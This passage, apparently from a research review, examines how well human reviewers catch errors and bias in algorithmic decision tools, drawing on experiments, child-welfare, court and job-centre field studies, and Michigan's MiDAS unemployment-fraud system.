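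The civil servants showed the opposite pattern. Among the 1,203 of Dutch descent, 5.0 per cent dismissed the low-scoring Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.3 per cent dismissed the low-scoring Dutch one, a significant difference on a two-sided test. The researchers surveyed them weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials used a discriminatory risk model. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms. Many participants mentioned it unprompted.

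Results from the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms offer some support for this explanation. They followed the algorithm's score 6.9 per cent of the time and the consultants' score 8.8 per cent, which was not a significant difference. But a smaller group is less likely to produce a significant result, and the difference was still in the same direction. The study cannot separate the effect of the scandal from that of professional training, or of a wish to look fair in a survey run by a government-linked panel. Nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

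Earlier experiments on criminal justice also found selective adherence. In 2019 Green and Yiling Chen, a computer scientist, published experiments in which members of the public read about arrested people and predicted how likely they were to reoffend. Only some participants saw an algorithm's risk score. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants followed the algorithm more closely when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one, which Green and Chen called "disparate interactions". Participants were also poor at judging the quality of the algorithm's predictions. Green reports in his review that the algorithm's advice could improve their accuracy, but that their decisions about when to depart from it were typically wrong.

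These experiments compared people who had a score with people who had none. They did not plant contrary evidence or compare the algorithm with a human adviser, so they measure how much a score influences people more than whether people can catch a bad one. In another 2019 experiment, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi used a similar task and found that the algorithm's predictions did not significantly change people's decisions, even when the researchers paid participants for correct answers. Laypeople in such studies do not reliably follow an algorithm, but departing from it often does not improve their decisions. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes a separate experiment in which human involvement made people more willing to use an automated system but reduced the accuracy of its decisions.

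Selective adherence could also hide a design error from an agency that relies on its reviewers' records. This happened in the earlier example, where the reviewer missed more of the false flags in group B. The Dutch and American results make such a difference between groups plausible, but none of the studies measured it for benefit claims.

### A preference that runs through the advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a hiring experiment in which the fault was a pattern across the outputs, and the researchers did not tell participants about it. They recruited 575 people in the United States through an online research site to screen applicants for 16 occupations, and had usable data from 528. In each round, a participant read five CVs and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two of the four qualified applicants were white, and two were Black,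 Asian or Hispanic. The fifth applicant was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him.

The researchers had checked with a separate group of people that the four qualified applicants were about equally good. Because participants had to choose three, most rounds ended with a majority of white or of non-white applicants. Participants did the first round without advice. In each of the next three rounds, they saw simulated AI recommendations with a different level of racial preference (none, moderate or extreme), in random order. The moderate preference copied how three real language models ranked CVs.

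Without AI recommendations, participants favoured the white applicants for high-status jobs 49 per cent of the time. This rose to 90 per cent when the AI recommended only the two white applicants, and fell to 9 per cent when it recommended only the non-white applicants. Under the moderate preference, the AI favoured white applicants for high-status jobs in about 74 per cent of cases, and participants did so in 75 per cent. Participants also followed the AI when its preference ran against the usual stereotypes, so selective adherence can't explain the result.

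Doubting the advice did not reliably stop people from following it. Those who called the recommendations poor still moved sharply towards non-white applicants for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white applicants. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations before the task appeared to increase by about 13 per cent the selection of applicants who did not fit the job's stereotype, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

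This experiment comes closer to a design error than the teacher study does. Each recommendation was defensible on its own because the recommended applicants were qualified. The fault was a racial preference across the recommendations. A participant had only three rounds of advice to notice it, and the strength of the preference changed from round to round. In the extreme round, she might have noticed that the AI had divided the applicants by race, but she could not have known whether it usually did so.

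Because the applicants were nearly equal, participants lost nothing by following the AI, and it gave them an easy way to break a tie. The result is therefore less relevant to an official who has a payslip that contradicts the software. It is more relevant when officials face evenly balanced cases, such as choosing which of several similar claims to investigate. But the participants were not recruiters or officials, and no real applicant lost an interview.

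The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with professionals and small real payments. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The version they called "fair" used age, education, income and an interview score. The version they called "generic" also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans.

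In 2023 they asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to pick one of these applicants from each of 12 pairs. One group had no AI, one had advice from the fair model and one had advice from the generic model. Each professional's payment depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The group without AI favoured women and Germans. The group with the fair model did not favour women but still favoured Germans. The group with the generic model disfavoured women and Italians.

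The professionals followed the fair and the discriminatory model to the same small extent. Even when the model graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. These descriptions are compatible, because a weak influence can add up over many decisions. If a grade raised the chance of choosing the man from 50 to 55 per cent in 10,000 pairs of one man and one woman, employers would hire 1,000 more men than women, even though no single decision would look as if the employer had simply followed the model.

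The researchers told the professionals that the generic model took account of gender and nationality and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also listed each characteristic with its effect on the grade, so a professional could see that an applicant had gained points for being male. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to a fault they know about, not whether they can find one. The professionals did not discount the generic model more than the fair one.

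Most participants would have earned more by following either model than they earned from their own choices, which gave them a financial reason not to override it. In later interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Benefit officials do not earn more when a claimant fails a check, but their targets and written guidance may also discourage overrides. An official who notices a design error can still leave it in place if she thinks correcting it is somebody else's job.

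### Explanations and a fault in the training data

Many policies call for explanations so that a reviewer can understand why the software produced its result. In principle, an explanation could help a reviewer catch a design error, because it gives information about the model that the case file lacks. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this with models they had deliberately corrupted in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022).

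The researchers planted the fault in the training data. In one set of hand X-rays, for example, they added a hospital's tag to every image from a child who had not reached puberty. A model trained on those images could predict the child's age group from the tag instead of the bones. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background as signals. They called a model faulty only if adding the signal to an ordinary image changed the prediction to the expected wrong class more than 85 per cent of the time. For a sound model, the figure had to be below 10 per cent.

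Researchers compared three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution highlights the parts of an image that influenced the prediction. Concept activation measures how much the model depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. Training point ranking shows the training examples that most affected the prediction.

In the human test, 200 people examined a model that identified dog breeds and rated, from one to five, how likely they were to recommend it for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and did not warn the other. Some participants saw one of the explanations, and others saw only the model's predictions. None of the explanations helped unwarned participants notice that a model relied on a spurious signal. Concept activation was the only one that helped those who had been warned, and only when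 the signal was visible in the image.

A second test, without participants, helps explain why. The researchers took images with no tag or stripe and compared the explanations from faulty and sound models. The explanations did not differ clearly enough for a user to identify the faulty model. A reviewer whose file lacks the signal might therefore see a reasonable explanation from a badly trained model. Feature attribution also raised false alarms by pointing to a signal in the image that the model did not use.

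Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether people can detect errors that come from training data. Its participants also had an advantage over officials, because they were asked to judge the model rather than decide one person's case. The result suggests that explanations work best for people who already suspect the fault. An official who knows that hostels do not issue tenancy agreements might see "type of address" in an explanation of Ruth's score and understand what had gone wrong, while a colleague who doesn't know this would probably think address type was a sensible factor for a fraud model to consider.

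Explanations could help reviewers more with benefit records than with images of dogs. A blurred background is hard to notice and put into words, whereas a benefits model uses named facts such as age and address, and a list of those is easier to read than a highlighted photograph. But participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment read that kind of list, with gender on it, and still followed the discriminatory model as much as the fair one.

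*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how far the negative result extends. It argues that some explanations may reveal a spurious pattern that the user does not know about, and proposes a way to compare how well explanation methods do this. The comparison would be useful to a specialist auditing a model, but it would not show that an official could use the same explanation during a review, because the official might miss the clue it contains.

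Green's review is also pessimistic about explanations for individual decisions. In several experiments, explanations did not help people make better use of a prediction, and in some they increased trust in advice that was wrong. People also trusted explanations unrelated to how the algorithm worked. One experiment found that showing people a model's internal workings made them worse at correcting its mistakes. Green uses these findings to argue against relying on human oversight. His review stops in 2022, and Wilson and colleagues describe later work as more mixed, with benefits that depend on the type of explanation and are greater on difficult tasks.

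### Faults and working conditions that remain untested

None of these experiments tested whether reviewers notice that a model predicts a poorly chosen outcome. For example, none gave doctors scores from a model that predicted cost when the aim was to find need, or asked caseworkers to review flags from a benefits model trained on officials' past mistakes. Adebayo and colleagues corrupted the training data, but in a study of images, and Gaudeul and colleagues used a discriminatory choice of inputs but disclosed it. The claim that reviewers cannot detect such faults from one file therefore rests mainly on the statistical argument, with some support from the experiments but few direct tests.

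The experiments were also too short to show whether experience helps. The volunteers in the face-matching study judged 12 pairs, the professionals in Italy and Germany judged 12 cases, and the participants in the hiring study saw three rounds of recommendations. With 200 flags, the reviewer in the earlier example had only about an even chance of detecting a gap between 60 and 75 per cent, so with 12 she would have almost none. An official who handles thousands of cases might therefore notice a pattern that these participants missed, provided that she learns which of her decisions were right.

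A better test would use a few hundred realistic files with known answers. Researchers could give one group of caseworkers a sound model and a second group a model trained on biased refusals, then count the individual results each group corrected and the model faults it reported. A third group could see the combined results of all the reviewers. If only the third group found the bias, the experiment would support audits over individual review. If the second group reported it early because they knew how claimants live, the objection that reviewers can draw on outside knowledge would look much stronger.

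The choice of participants matters for a similar reason. Only the third Dutch study sampled civil servants, and they worked in many fields and were deciding about a school. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper about access to SNAP food benefits, mentions a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions when its answers were accurate. That task is closer to the daily work of a benefits office, but somebody can usually look up the answer to a factual question, so a wrong answer resembles a case error more than a fault in a risk score.

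Laypeople may do worse than officials because they lack training and do not know the rules, or better because they are fresh, have few cases and know that someone is studying them. Hypothetical stakes could also bias the results in either direction. Participants who wrongly dismiss an imaginary teacher harm nobody, which could make them careless. But they also face no manager, backlog or blame for paying a claim that turns out to be fraudulent, so they have less reason than officials to accept a doubtful flag.

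The experiments also differ from agency work in how often errors occur. Three-quarters of the pairs in the face-matching study were false matches, and every participant in the Dutch studies saw a score that conflicted with the evidence. In many agencies, a reviewer might see a long run of acceptable outputs before a bad one. If Alon-Barkat and Busuioc are right that trust grows with repeated use of a reliable system, reviewers there will be less watchful than participants were in a single session.

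## Field data: what officials do with scores in real agencies

Field studies show how officials use scores in real cases under their usual workload, but researchers can rarely plant errors in a live system and often can't find out what the right decision would have been. The most informative studies rely on an accident or on an agency that agreed to randomise.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

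Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. For each report, a call worker decides whether to screen it in, which sends a social worker to the family, or to screen it out. In August 2016 the county gave its call workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, software that condenses hundreds of administrative records about a family into a score from 1 to 20.

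In the version of the tool studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), one model predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home after an investigation, and another predicted whether somebody would call the hotline about the child again. Neither model predicted harm to the child. The worker saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. If any child's removal score reached 18, the screen also showed a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen the report out.

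A technical fault then corrupted some of the scores. The tool's database queries wrongly returned zero for some values, including some about a family's past involvement with child welfare. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with those shown on workers' screens. They used 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

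Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They screened in 66 per cent of reports with a mandatory label, but only 57 per cent of those labelled by mistake. The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. The social workers who visited these families tended to agree with the call workers. They opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports in that band and for 15 per cent of the others.

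Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. Outside the highest band, they screened in overestimated reports about as often as correctly scored ones. Most families with a false mandatory label (57 per cent) still got an investigation. Some of them probably needed one, since a family whose score was slightly inflated could still be at high risk.

The study is retrospective, and one of its results is hard to explain. Workers screened in roughly the same share of reports that deserved the mandatory label, whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Yet that share had risen from 58 to 71 per cent when the county introduced the tool. The tool may have made workers read the records more carefully in general, or the families with badly wrong scores may have differed from the rest.

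The study also measures correctness against the model itself. It counts a worker as having corrected an error if she sided with the score the model would have given with the right data. If removal from home is a poor outcome to predict, the corrected score has the same fault as the displayed one, and this comparison can't reveal it.

The technical fault was a design error, but workers could have detected it from a single file, since they could look up the correct history in the county's database and had also heard the call. They had learned to judge reports from this material before the tool existed. But the tool did not show its inputs, so a worker could think that a score looked low for a family with a long record without knowing that the software had counted the record as empty. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if they had seen the inputs, which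 implies that they did not detect it. They corrected individual cases while the fault continued to cause new errors.

This protection came from having a second way to find out the truth, which the official who handled Ruth's claim lacked. De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether the result would last even in Allegheny, because workers hired after 2016 would never have practised without a score.

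Similarly, judges in Maryland received sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated by hand. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, the judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high but follow ones that were mistakenly low for violent offences. The Allegheny workers did the opposite, correcting low scores more than high ones. Both groups caught some errors, but which ones seems to depend on the setting.

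### Racial gaps with and without the workers

A second study of the same tool comes closer to testing whether workers can offset a design error. In 2022 Cheng and colleagues reported that decisions based on the score alone would have differed more between Black and white children than the decisions of workers who used it. The county then told the researchers that its own analysis used different data and exclusions, and sent them a new dataset. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats every calculation with the new data. The corrected figures give the share of children screened in when workers had a choice.

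| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers using the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The "score alone" row is hypothetical. It assumes that the county would have investigated every child the tool rated high-risk, which is 58 per cent of the children and more than the workers chose to investigate. The larger number of children flagged does not explain the wider gap, because the mandatory label covered only 26 per cent of the children and still went to 32.5 per cent of the Black children and 20.8 per cent of the white children, a gap of 11.7 points.

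Workers kept most of the score's racial gap out of their decisions. This finding held when the data changed, even though every number changed with it. It is the strongest field evidence for human review. If the county had automated the decision, the gap would have been more than twice as wide.

In the first row of the table, the gap was 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 points with it, so a more modest reading is that workers may have gone on judging Black and white families much as they always had. Stapleton and colleagues are wary of comparing the two periods because other things could have changed between them. But the table gives little reason to think that workers made fairer decisions with the software than without it.

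A smaller gap is also not necessarily more accurate. If Black children in the county faced greater danger on average, perhaps because their families were poorer, treating the two groups equally would leave some Black children unprotected. If officials had watched Black families more closely in the past, the records would exaggerate the danger, and the workers would have been right to discount the score. Telling these possibilities apart would require a measure of actual harm, but the county only has data on removals and repeat calls.

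These records do little to establish how accurate the score and the workers were. In the original analysis, the score alone was correct for 51.0 per cent of children and the workers for 46.5 per cent. With the corrected data, the score was correct for 48.4 per cent and the workers for 50.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was more accurate. They also point out that an investigation can change the outcome it is supposed to test, and that workers thought they should be predicting something different from what the tool predicts.

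That disagreement matters for individual review. A worker who thinks removal from home is the wrong thing to predict has, in a sense, noticed a problem with the outcome variable, and she can give the score less weight in every case. But the gap could shrink even if no worker knew that the score was harsher on Black children, and no worker could have measured that disparity from her own calls. The researchers found it by comparing 17,292 Black children with 15,596 white children.

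In other agencies, the score may be fairer than the official's judgment. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which giving child protection workers access to a risk score reduced racial gaps in investigations among children with low scores. It suggests that a low score prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. According to the paper, the result might not hold where families, training or workers' beliefs are different.

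### Judges with pretrial and sentencing scores

Judges are the most closely studied users of risk scores. A pretrial score estimates whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again if released, and a sentencing score estimates whether a convicted person will reoffend. Kentucky has used pretrial algorithms since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (August 2023) lists Alabama, Colorado, Idaho, Illinois and Oregon among the states that used some form of risk assessment at sentencing.

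Reformers hoped that scores would let courts lock up fewer people without more crime. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found little change in incarceration and stressed that the effect depends on how judges use the tools. Their fuller study of sentencing, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Judges did respond to the scores, and an early version of the paper reports longer sentences for people with high scores and shorter ones for people with low scores. It also reports that judges seemed to use the scores less over time, whereas Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected trust to grow.

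The judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that the judges had other aims. Age is the clearest example. Young people reoffend more often, so they score high, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than the score implies may have assessed the risk correctly but think that a sentence should also serve other purposes.

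Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of a score from the effect of a recommendation. Kentucky's judges could already see defendants' risk scores when the state began recommending leniency for those below a cut-off in June 2011. Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a summary of an earlier version of the paper, explains that defendants above the cut-off received no recommendation, so Albright could use them as a comparison. Although the recommendation gave judges no new information about risk, it raised the number of lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases.

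Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that she followed the official advice. If Albright is right, how often judges override the same score might depend partly on who would be blamed for the result.

Judges' discretion also affected racial gaps, but in the opposite direction from Allegheny. In Kentucky, the gap between Black and white defendants grew after the reform, according to work by Albright that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise. Judges in whiter counties followed the lenient recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often override advice to release defendants and detain them instead. These are real cases of the selective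 adherence that the experiments detected only weakly.

None of this shows whether an individual override was right. That is hard to determine because nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated these missing outcomes in bail cases and compared each judge's overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had chosen which cases to override at random.

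This result is damaging for human review. It is harder to explain as judges pursuing other aims than the sentencing study's result, because the law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. But it also implies that about a tenth of the judges did at least as well as the algorithm. An agency that could identify these judges might learn what they noticed. A court could not identify them just by counting overrides.

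### Randomised trials of a pretrial score

Imai and colleagues ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial risk score that comes with a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice. The judge received the score and recommendation in randomly chosen cases and neither in the rest. The judge then chose between a signature bond, which releases a person on a promise to return, and cash bail.

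Random assignment removes the main weakness of before-and-after studies, because the two sets of cases should differ only by chance. The trial ran for 30 months, from 2017 to 2019, but *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the 2020 analysis looked at a single judge. It therefore provided little evidence about a courthouse where judges vary as much as they did in Kentucky and Virginia.

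The later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), finds that showing the judge the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. In cases where the judge did not see the score, the judge's decision and the score's recommendation were both a signature bond 54.1 per cent of the time. In another 20.7 per cent, the judge chose a signature bond but the recommendation was cash bail. The reverse was less common, so the recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions. The paper also estimates that following the recommendations automatically would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge's.

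This conflicts with what Angelova and colleagues found for bail judges. The two studies differed in instruments, places and methods, and one judge in Wisconsin may have resembled the better tenth. The estimate for the score alone also needs more caution than the rest, because the score alone didn't decide any defendant's case in the trial. The researchers had to infer what would have happened from cases where the judge and the score agreed, and from limits on what could have happened in the others.

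A more recent trial of the same instrument in Utah aims to reduce this uncertainty. *Triage Score* (2026) compares a judge alone, a judge with the score and the score alone, using all the information the judges had when they decided. Researchers can therefore compare defendants who looked alike to the judge but received different decisions. The method could eventually show which kinds of case benefit from a human decision, which matters more to a court than an average across all cases.

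These trials do not test whether judges notice design errors. They randomised who saw a score, but every score came from the same instrument. To test detection, a court would have to give some judges a faulty version, which De-Arteaga and colleagues say would be unethical in a setting like child protection.

### Polish clerks who rarely said no

Clerks in Poland's job centres rarely changed the software's results. In 2014 the government introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Clerks in almost 350 towns and cities entered answers from an interview, the software combined them with registration data, and the clerk could accept or change the resulting profile. *Poland*, a report by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, says that early statistics showed clerks changing just under 1 per cent of results.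 Later figures were below 4 per cent.

The clerks had reasons to agree that had little to do with trust in the software. They lacked time to consider each case and feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned their decision. They also had to justify changing a profile, but not accepting one. Many clerks apparently accepted results from a tool that their own offices thought was bad. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of the local offices called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed.

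*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) uses the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for a process that seems to involve human judgment but does not. It compares this to the shutter sound on a phone camera that has no shutter. Some Polish offices seem to fit the description, since AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer's result was final. In others, the profile was one part of a broader assessment.

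Clerks also influenced the result in a way that the override rate misses. They had to match each reply in a seemingly open-ended interview to a fixed list, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who wanted a different profile could choose a different option and then accept what the software produced, which would be recorded as agreement. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, looks beyond clerks' habits of thought and identifies policy, organisation, professional norms and technology as influences on whether clerks can oversee software at all.

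The Polish software also had a design error that no clerk could have found by reading a file. Officials had tuned the formula to put fixed shares of the unemployed into each profile, at first 20, 60 and 20 per cent. A person's profile therefore depended partly on a decision about how to divide the budget, although the law said that help should suit the person's needs. A clerk might see that the third profile was wrong for a particular person, but had no way of learning that the formula had to put a fixed share of people there.

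The national audit office found that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile, which often meant they got no help. After the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified which data the tool could use, the government moved to abolish profiling by December 2019.

### Reading an override rate

Override rates are easy to collect, and agencies and regulators both use them. The rate alone is not enough to distinguish good review from bad, even if a rate near zero, like Poland's, looks like rubber-stamping. Green reports that developers of risk tools cite overrides as proof that humans remain in charge, and that under several official guidance documents, a decision counts as automated if officials agree with the software too often.

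Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of the wrong ones that reviewers override, and a the share of the right ones that they override. For a yes-or-no decision,

override rate = eh + (1 − e)a,

and

share of decisions wrong after review = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)a.

Four imaginary offices, each with 1,000 recommendations, show how far apart the two figures can be.

| Office | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
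|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10% | 40 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 180 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| D | 300 | 9 | 1 | 1% | 292 |

An agency can't tell from the number of overrides whether review reduces errors, because that depends on whether more than half of the overrides are right. Two offices can have the same software and the same override rate but different results. Reviewers in office A remove most of the errors, while those in office B choose which cases to override at random, as most of the judges in the bail study appeared to do, and end up with more errors than the software made. Offices C and D can both have very few overrides for different reasons. C has excellent software and attentive reviewers, while D has bad software that hardly anyone questions.

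Pressure can also change how often officials override an algorithm without improving their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* studies American bail judges who face partisan elections. Just before a competitive election, judges were much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Someone who looked only at overrides might have concluded that the judges had briefly become more careless or learned to trust good advice.

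A target for overrides would be even worse. If a regulator required officials to disagree in 10 per cent of cases, office C could comply only by overriding about 90 right recommendations. To judge the reviewers, an agency needs to know which recommendations were right in a random sample of those they accepted as well as those they changed. In Allegheny, researchers could approximate this because they could recalculate the scores. In sentencing it may be impossible even in principle, since people who disagree about the purpose of a sentence will disagree about which overrides were mistakes.

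The override rate is also a poor guide to design errors. Suppose office D's 300 errors all come from a formula that undervalues one kind of disability. If reviewers corrected all of them, the override rate would rise to 30 per cent and managers might look for the cause, but if reviewers corrected only nine, there would be no sign that the formula was wrong.

### A second reader at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

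Some of these failures may have nothing to do with software. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides large numbers of appeals from veterans who were refused government benefits, and it does so without a predictive model. From 2003 to 2016, a separate team of lawyers checked a random sample of about one in 20 draft decisions before the Board issued them. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), Ho and colleagues treated this as a natural experiment, because random selection meant that the reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have been equally good to begin with.

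The second reading made no appreciable difference. Veterans appealed reviewed and unreviewed decisions at about the same rate, and the higher court found fault with both about equally often. Appeals are an imperfect measure of error, since some veterans accept a wrong decision and some appeal a right one, but random selection should have made such behavior similar in both groups.

These reviewers had advantages that most officials lack. They were lawyers, they had the whole file, and many of the mistakes they were looking for, such as a failure to address evidence or give adequate reasons, were visible in that file. Individual review should work best on errors of this kind. Ho and colleagues used the Board's internal records to explain why it did not work. The Board used the programme to measure its own accuracy, and the aim of reporting a high figure conflicted with finding and correcting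 errors.

The result means that an agency cannot assume its reviewers will correct errors at a given rate, even ordinary case errors. The Allegheny workers, who had their own evidence and a habit of independent judgment, corrected many wrong scores. The Board's lawyers had the evidence too, but they worked for a programme whose success depended on finding few mistakes. A second reader could still be useful, because a team with different incentives might have caught more.

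## Official inquiries into benefit systems

Official inquiries can obtain internal emails, legal advice and staff instructions, which outside researchers rarely see, so they can explain how a fault survived after someone noticed it. Benefit agencies in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands kept faulty systems running while officials, tribunals or courts examined individual cases. The advances model at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is a milder case, because the department's own analysts found the problem and the delays were short.

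### Michigan: silence as proof of fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people who had been overpaid and decide whether they had committed fraud. The software compared what claimants had said with their employers' records. If the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, the software issued a finding of fraud, according to a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a lawsuit by people the system had accused. The claimant then owed the money back with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

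Many people missed the questionnaire. According to Michigan AFL-CIO's *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI "Robofraud" & Veterans Home*, a trade union's account of a state audit, the agency sent messages to obscure online mailboxes, often six months or more later. People who had found jobs by then had little reason to log in, and the software treated their failure to respond as evidence that they had meant to cheat.

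The agency also averaged wages over each quarter. Suppose Dana earns $600 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. Her employer reports $3,600 for the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, that is about $277 a week, so she appears to have hidden $277 in each week she claimed benefits, even though she correctly reported earning nothing in those weeks. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

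Some accusations rested on missing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a republished Detroit Free Press story, reports that a fault in importing records into the $47 million system, MiDAS, often left it without the information it needed to decide whether fraud had occurred. The system's faults were in its fixed rules and the data fed to them, although Psyche calls MiDAS a predictive tool. Psyche also reports that the agency's penalty revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million, which gave the agency little financial reason to look for mistakes.

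### Why Michigan has several error rates

Published accounts give different error rates for MiDAS because they count different cases.

| Fraud findings counted | Number | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-only findings in the first partial review, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer-only findings in the final review, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Findings with staff involvement, reviewed by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
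| Findings with staff involvement in the final review, August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93 per cent figure comes from a review that covered fewer than half of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged. Reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of the 22,427 cases they examined, according to *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), in the union newspaper Michigan Building Trades. The 85 per cent figure comes from the complete review, which the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). If the complete review included all the earlier cases and did not change their results, the agency overturned about 74 per cent of the remaining computer-only findings, so the first batch had an above-average error rate. The 85 per cent figure better describes the system as a whole.

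The state auditor found that judges affirmed fraud in only 8 per cent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who appealed may have had stronger cases than people who did not.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency says that in most overturned fraud findings, the claimant had still been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency is describing its own mistakes, but its account is consistent with a system that inferred intent from an unanswered questionnaire. The distinction would have mattered to claimants, who might have owed $1,000 for an honest mistake and $5,000 for fraud.

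### What Michigan's staff did and did not catch

Staff appeared to do better than the software, with 44 per cent of their findings overturned compared with 85 per cent of the software's. Psyche describes the staff's record as not much better than a coin flip. The figures cannot show how much staff involvement helped, because the agency did not assign cases to staff at random. It explained in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) that it referred some cases to an investigator, and that these cases also involved contact with the claimant. The computer-only group probably included more people who never replied, whom the default rule was most likely to accuse wrongly.

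The review also covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so its 22,589 cases leave out anyone an investigator cleared. Suppose investigators never cleared a guilty person, so that the roughly 12,650 findings that survived the review were all the true cases they had received. If 85 per cent of the accusations they received were false, they must have started with about 71,700 false ones and rejected 61,700 of them, or 86 per cent. If only 44 per cent were false, they rejected none. Both scenarios produce the same published error rate. The first is far-fetched because it requires so many accusations, but the published totals don't show where between the two the true figure lies.

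The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists the agency's reasons for overturning 6,872 cases in which staff had looked at the file and found fraud. Averaged wages accounted for 72 per cent, or about 4,950 cases. In another 15 per cent, the agency had since reached the claimant and learned something new.

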